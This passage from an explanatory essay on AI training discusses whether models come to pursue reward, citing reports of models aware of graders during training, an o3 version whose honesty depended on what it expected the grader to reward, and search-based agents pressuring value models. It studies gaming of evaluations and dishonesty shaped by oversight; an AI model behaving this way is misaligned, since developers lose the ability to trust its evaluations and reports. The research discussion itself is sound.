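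Højmark and colleagues review other recent evidence for the same conclusion, including Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic reported signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. It also reported that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so some of that reward had depended on thinking about the grader.

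None of this would meet Turner's conditions for his prediction to fail. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would have to choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in many settings, and also interfere with the reward signal itself. The late o3 version's behavior was less extreme, but it is still a problem for value-child because the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward, which is how evaluation-child behaves.

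### Agents that plan by search

Turner's prediction about reward covers only training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with, as he said in a note added in 2023. A critic objected that this leaves out systems such as AlphaZero, and argued that very capable AIs will surely plan and search.

The exclusion is important to the robustness argument because in Christiano's benchmark, a tree search ranks continuations by their learned scores every time the agent acts. The programmers wrote the pursuit of high scores into the algorithm, so training doesn't have to instil a desire for them. All five premises then apply to each decision, and only limits on the search, such as sampling just a few plans from a learned generator, reduce the pressure on the value model.

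An agent could also use search as a tool. One participant in the 2023 debate described an agent that gives a planning routine a specific subgoal and then decides what to do with the result. The routine searches for ways to reach the subgoal, not for ways to raise the agent's overall score. It would attack the value model only if the agent set "maximize my own value function" as the subgoal, which the participant saw no reason to expect.

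This moves the optimization pressure to the test for each subgoal. An assistant that tells its planner to find the cheapest flight may get one with a nine-hour overnight wait, because the test counted only price. The assistant can reject the plan if it scores badly on the assistant's other values. This is a safeguard because the planner did not optimize the flight to get past those values. It becomes weaker if the planner learns from experience which plans the assistant accepts, because that learning favors plans whose flaws the assistant overlooks.

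Today's language-model agents mostly plan by reasoning in text, with no separate search program, so what their planning aims at depends on training. Developers may not be able to tell what that aim is from ordinary behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns the same reward as one that pursues the goals its developers intended, so further training does not favour the second. A developer who tries to build value-child could therefore end up with evaluation-child, and the value model would then need the robustness that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.
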